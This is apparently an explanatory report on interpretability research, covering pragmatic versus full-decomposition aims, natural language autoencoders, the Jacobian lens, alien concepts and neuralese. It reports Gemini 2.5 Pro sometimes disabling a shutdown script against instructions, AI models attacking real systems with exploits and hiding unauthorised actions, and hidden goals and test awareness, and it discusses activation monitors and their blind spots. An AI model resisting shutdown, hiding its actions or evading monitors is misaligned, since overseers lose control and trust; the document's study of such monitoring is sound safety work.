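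In another case, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside it. They gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply, although the behaviour looked like a drive for self-preservation. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

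This approach needs only a modest form of uniqueness, not one correct explanation of a model or even one correct set of parts. A tool that works on the proxy task will work on the real problem only if the model uses the same representation in both, and the proxy score won't show whether it does. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a strategic liar. The team recommends looking regularly for such failures, but a reviewer complains in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

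Other critics think the approach will produce too little understanding. One commenter on the post asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Another replies that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods which look inside a model take a lot of resources but have to compete on task scores with less demanding methods that don't look inside, so only work that scores well survives.

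This is a real risk, though a task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment the DeepMind team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science. It reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in reaching it.

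### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI models have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led it to act that way. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

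The other main reason is that outsiders can learn less from what models write. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own finding about Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, perhaps partly because of the problems with using learned features and neurons as units. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that do this, but it doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

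### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which found unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a short description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average value of

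‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers.

Both start as copies of the model under study. An unprepared copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the pair on text summaries written by another Claude model. The reconstructions then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

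The formula doesn't require the description to mean what it appears to mean. If the verbaliser produced "rabbit" whenever the model was representing banks, and the reconstructor learned to interpret "rabbit" as banks, the error would be just as small. The descriptions seem to stay readable because of the training on summaries and a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far.

The descriptions still contain mistakes. If a passage is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

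The team also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme for "grab it", the descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the descriptions with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

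At present, a description is most useful as a lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers followed this lead and confirmed it when they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A description of what a model is secretly planning is harder to confirm. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the monitor may have made it up, and that nobody can trace a claim in the description back to a particular part of the activation.

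*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a tool of this kind that is easier to check. Feng's model writes a passage that should strongly activate a direction, rather than a description of the direction, and anyone can run the passage through the original model to see whether it does. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the passages reproduced new activations better than a natural language autoencoder did, and they activated 89 per cent of the autoencoder features held back for testing.

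The check confirms that a passage activates the direction, but a person still has to work out which aspect of the passage matters, as Quine's linguist did with "gavagai". A passage about a rabbit is also about a small animal, and may also be about a garden or food. Only further passages can show which of these activates the direction.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces another tool for reading activations, the Jacobian lens, which finds the single words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

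A tiny change to one number in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix is a table of these effects for every number. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*. They multiply an activation *h* by *J*, rescale the result and apply the model's output weights, which give every word in the vocabulary a score.

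The averaging almost removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "soccer" by 4 in a quarter of contexts and has no effect in the rest. The average is 1, so the direction counts as a general disposition to say "soccer". If the score rose by 4 in only one context out of a thousand, the average would be 0.004.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

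The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which handles text positions that distort the average. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this weighting mostly removes the clusters that give poor readings.

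### Do these tools assume a unique representation?

Neither kind of tool requires an activation to have only one correct description. The natural language autoencoder generates its words partly at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time. The Jacobian lens has more word directions than the layer has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as many different sums of them. If "fruit" has the direction (1, 1), "orange" (1, 0) and "lemon" (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be "fruit" alone or "orange" plus "lemon". Gurnee and colleagues prefer combinations of a few words, usually at most 25, and say this limit is somewhat arbitrary.

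The readings depend on content being fairly determinate, since a word is informative only if it means the same thing each time. "Fictional" appeared in the lens when a model seemed to recognise a test, and also when it was playing a character. To tell which is happening, an auditor has to look at the context or intervene.

Anyone who concludes that a concept is absent because the lens doesn't detect it is also assuming that the model has only one internal copy of it. Experiments with the lens provide evidence against that, because the lens reads only the small part of a concept's direction that controls what the model reports. The researchers found a direction for each of many concepts and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the direction's variance. They then tried to change which item the model reported by swapping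 one part or the other, always by the same amount. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

A model can use a concept without putting it in the part the lens reads. In one test, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When the model was asked only for the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar case in which suppressing the lens direction for Spanish disrupts explicit report and flexible reasoning, but not automatic processing of the language. The model seems to have at least two ways of using the same fact, and the lens shows one of them.

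A safety team that wants to know what a model is deliberating about may care most about the part the lens reads. But the lens might never show a harmful habit that works like the choice of an adjective.

### Keeping what valid explanations share

If a network has several correct explanations, researchers can report only what those explanations have in common instead of choosing between them. This aim fits explanatory pluralism, the view that one thing can have several correct explanations, none of which is the real one. Reporting only the common part assumes that uniqueness in the fourth sense is false, but that the explanations share something.

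The comparison with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics shows what this could mean. For a pendulum of mass *m* and length *l*, the Lagrangian description starts from

*L* = ½*ml*²*ω*² + *mgl* cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle from the vertical, *ω* is how fast the angle is changing and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The Hamiltonian description uses the momentum *p* = *ml*²*ω* instead of *ω*. Both predict that *ω* changes at the rate −(*g*/*l*) sin *θ*.

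Physicists can also add *cω* to *L*, for any constant *c*, without changing the motion. The momentum *p* then becomes *ml*²*ω* + *c*, so its value depends on the choice of *c*, but the pendulum's predicted position at any given time does not. The position is therefore a fact about the pendulum, while the value of *p* is partly a matter of convention. In a neural network, the label on a neuron might be like *p*, and the effect of switching the neuron off might be like the position.

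Researchers need to drop only the claims on which valid explanations contradict each other, such as whether a neuron computes "not both" or "neither". Keeping only what all valid explanations share can leave almost nothing. For example, the two explanations of the smoke alarm, one for each detector, have no part in common. But they don't conflict, so researchers can combine them and say that either detector is enough to set off the alarm.

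To check whether they have succeeded, researchers could extract explanations independently, keep the predictions that follow from all of them, and test those predictions on new interventions. But nobody can list every valid explanation of a large model. If a team samples ten at random and the same prediction follows from all ten, up to 26 per cent of valid explanations could still lead to a different prediction, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real samples are also less varied than random ones, since researchers tend to use the same few methods.

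### Concepts with no human name

All three aims so far involve expressing what a model does in terms people understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which it calls xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate one, tell when it is active and use it to change the model's behaviour without being able to say what it represents.

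They distinguish this from the more familiar questions of what form a representation takes, such as a direction or a circle, and whether separate models share it. Two models could converge on the same simple direction, and people might still not know what it means. A concept also isn't alien just because a language lacks a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English doesn't, but its speakers can still see the difference.

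Part of their case is a mathematical argument that some properties have no finite description. Finite descriptions can be numbered, shortest first. Given an infinite sequence of internal states, we can define a property that state number *n* has exactly when description number *n* is false of it. This property disagrees with each description on at least one state, so no finite description picks it out. The same is true of most properties of an infinite set of states.

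The argument is weaker for real models because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. A network therefore has only finitely many states, and a long enough list can describe any property of them. That list might be too long for anyone to grasp, which would make the property alien in practice. But the argument doesn't show that trained models use such properties, and Pierucci and colleagues treat whether they do as an empirical question.

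They want to identify such a state by a repeatable procedure and record what it does, rather than translate it. Suppose a direction becomes active when a model processes certain legal contracts or chess positions, and also just before it deletes files, and that suppressing the direction stops the deletions. Developers could monitor the direction even if nobody knew what the contracts and chess positions had in common. Newman's problem is less serious here than it was for pure structure, because the description ties the state to particular inputs and outputs. This approach succeeds if researchers can find the state again and predict its effects on new inputs.

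This aim allows people and models to represent a concept differently, and it doesn't require a state to have one correct human label. It still requires the state to be stable. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find quite different features, so a strange feature from one run may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

Researchers may also mistake a concept they don't yet understand for an alien one. The networks that multiplied on a clock face seemed to use an unfamiliar method until someone arranged the numbers by exponent. A list of a state's effects also covers only the situations developers have tried, whereas knowing that the state represents deception would let them predict what to expect in others.

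### Which aim fits which answer

The four senses of uniqueness can come apart, so each has its own consequences for research.

| Sense of uniqueness | Aim it favours if true | Aim it favours if false |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate content | Full decomposition, with a correct label for each part | Reporting what the reasonable labels share, or describing states by their effects |
| Single internal copy | Partial tools, because a test in one setting carries over to others | Several partial tools for monitoring, and a fuller decomposition for removing knowledge |
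| Shared representation | Full decomposition, because work on one model can be reused on the next | Partial tools that developers retest on each model, or describing each model's own concepts |
| One correct explanation | Full decomposition | Reporting what valid explanations share |

In the case described in the second row, extra copies of a piece of knowledge make a complete account more necessary for removing that knowledge, but also harder to produce.

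The right aim also depends on time and resources, not only on uniqueness. A model might have exactly one correct explanation that would take 20 years to find, and a company that plans to release the model next month would still need a probe. The DeepMind team's argument is mostly a practical one like this, since it allows that more ambitious projects could succeed with enough time and investment. The answer may also differ between concepts. A model could represent the days of the week in one orderly circle, as people might expect, but represent lying in several unrelated ways.

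### If a model writes out less of its reasoning

Current models solve hard problems by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, a process called chain-of-thought. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) calls its value for safety accidental, because developers introduced it to let models reason for longer. People and weaker, more trusted models can read the steps because they are in ordinary language. In the alternative, called "neuralese", a model passes its intermediate thoughts along as vectors.

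If an AGI wrote out less of its reasoning, tools that read activations would become more important and harder to check. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning catches 60 per cent of harmful plans, and an activation monitor independently catches 50 per cent. Together they catch 80 per cent. If written reasoning caught only 20 per cent, the total would fall to 60 per cent, and the monitor would have to catch 75 per cent to bring it back to 80. Researchers would also lose one of the best ways to confirm a monitor's reports. The DeepMind team could solve its shutdown case with little effort because Gemini's written reasoning showed its confusion.

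This urgency favours partial tools, as Lindsey argues. It also makes their gaps more serious, because other methods would be less likely to catch what they miss. The Jacobian lens could be especially prone to such gaps, because it finds thoughts in the form a model might use to report them. A model that never had to put its intermediate steps into words might be less likely to keep them in that form. Researchers would then have to rely more on repeatable effects, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, even for concepts that people could in principle understand.

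Developers may have some control over whether a model reasons in a form that people can read. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations eliminated most of the improvement. Training a model to explain itself on request can therefore change which concepts it uses in its silent reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether such training could keep most of an AGI's reasoning readable.
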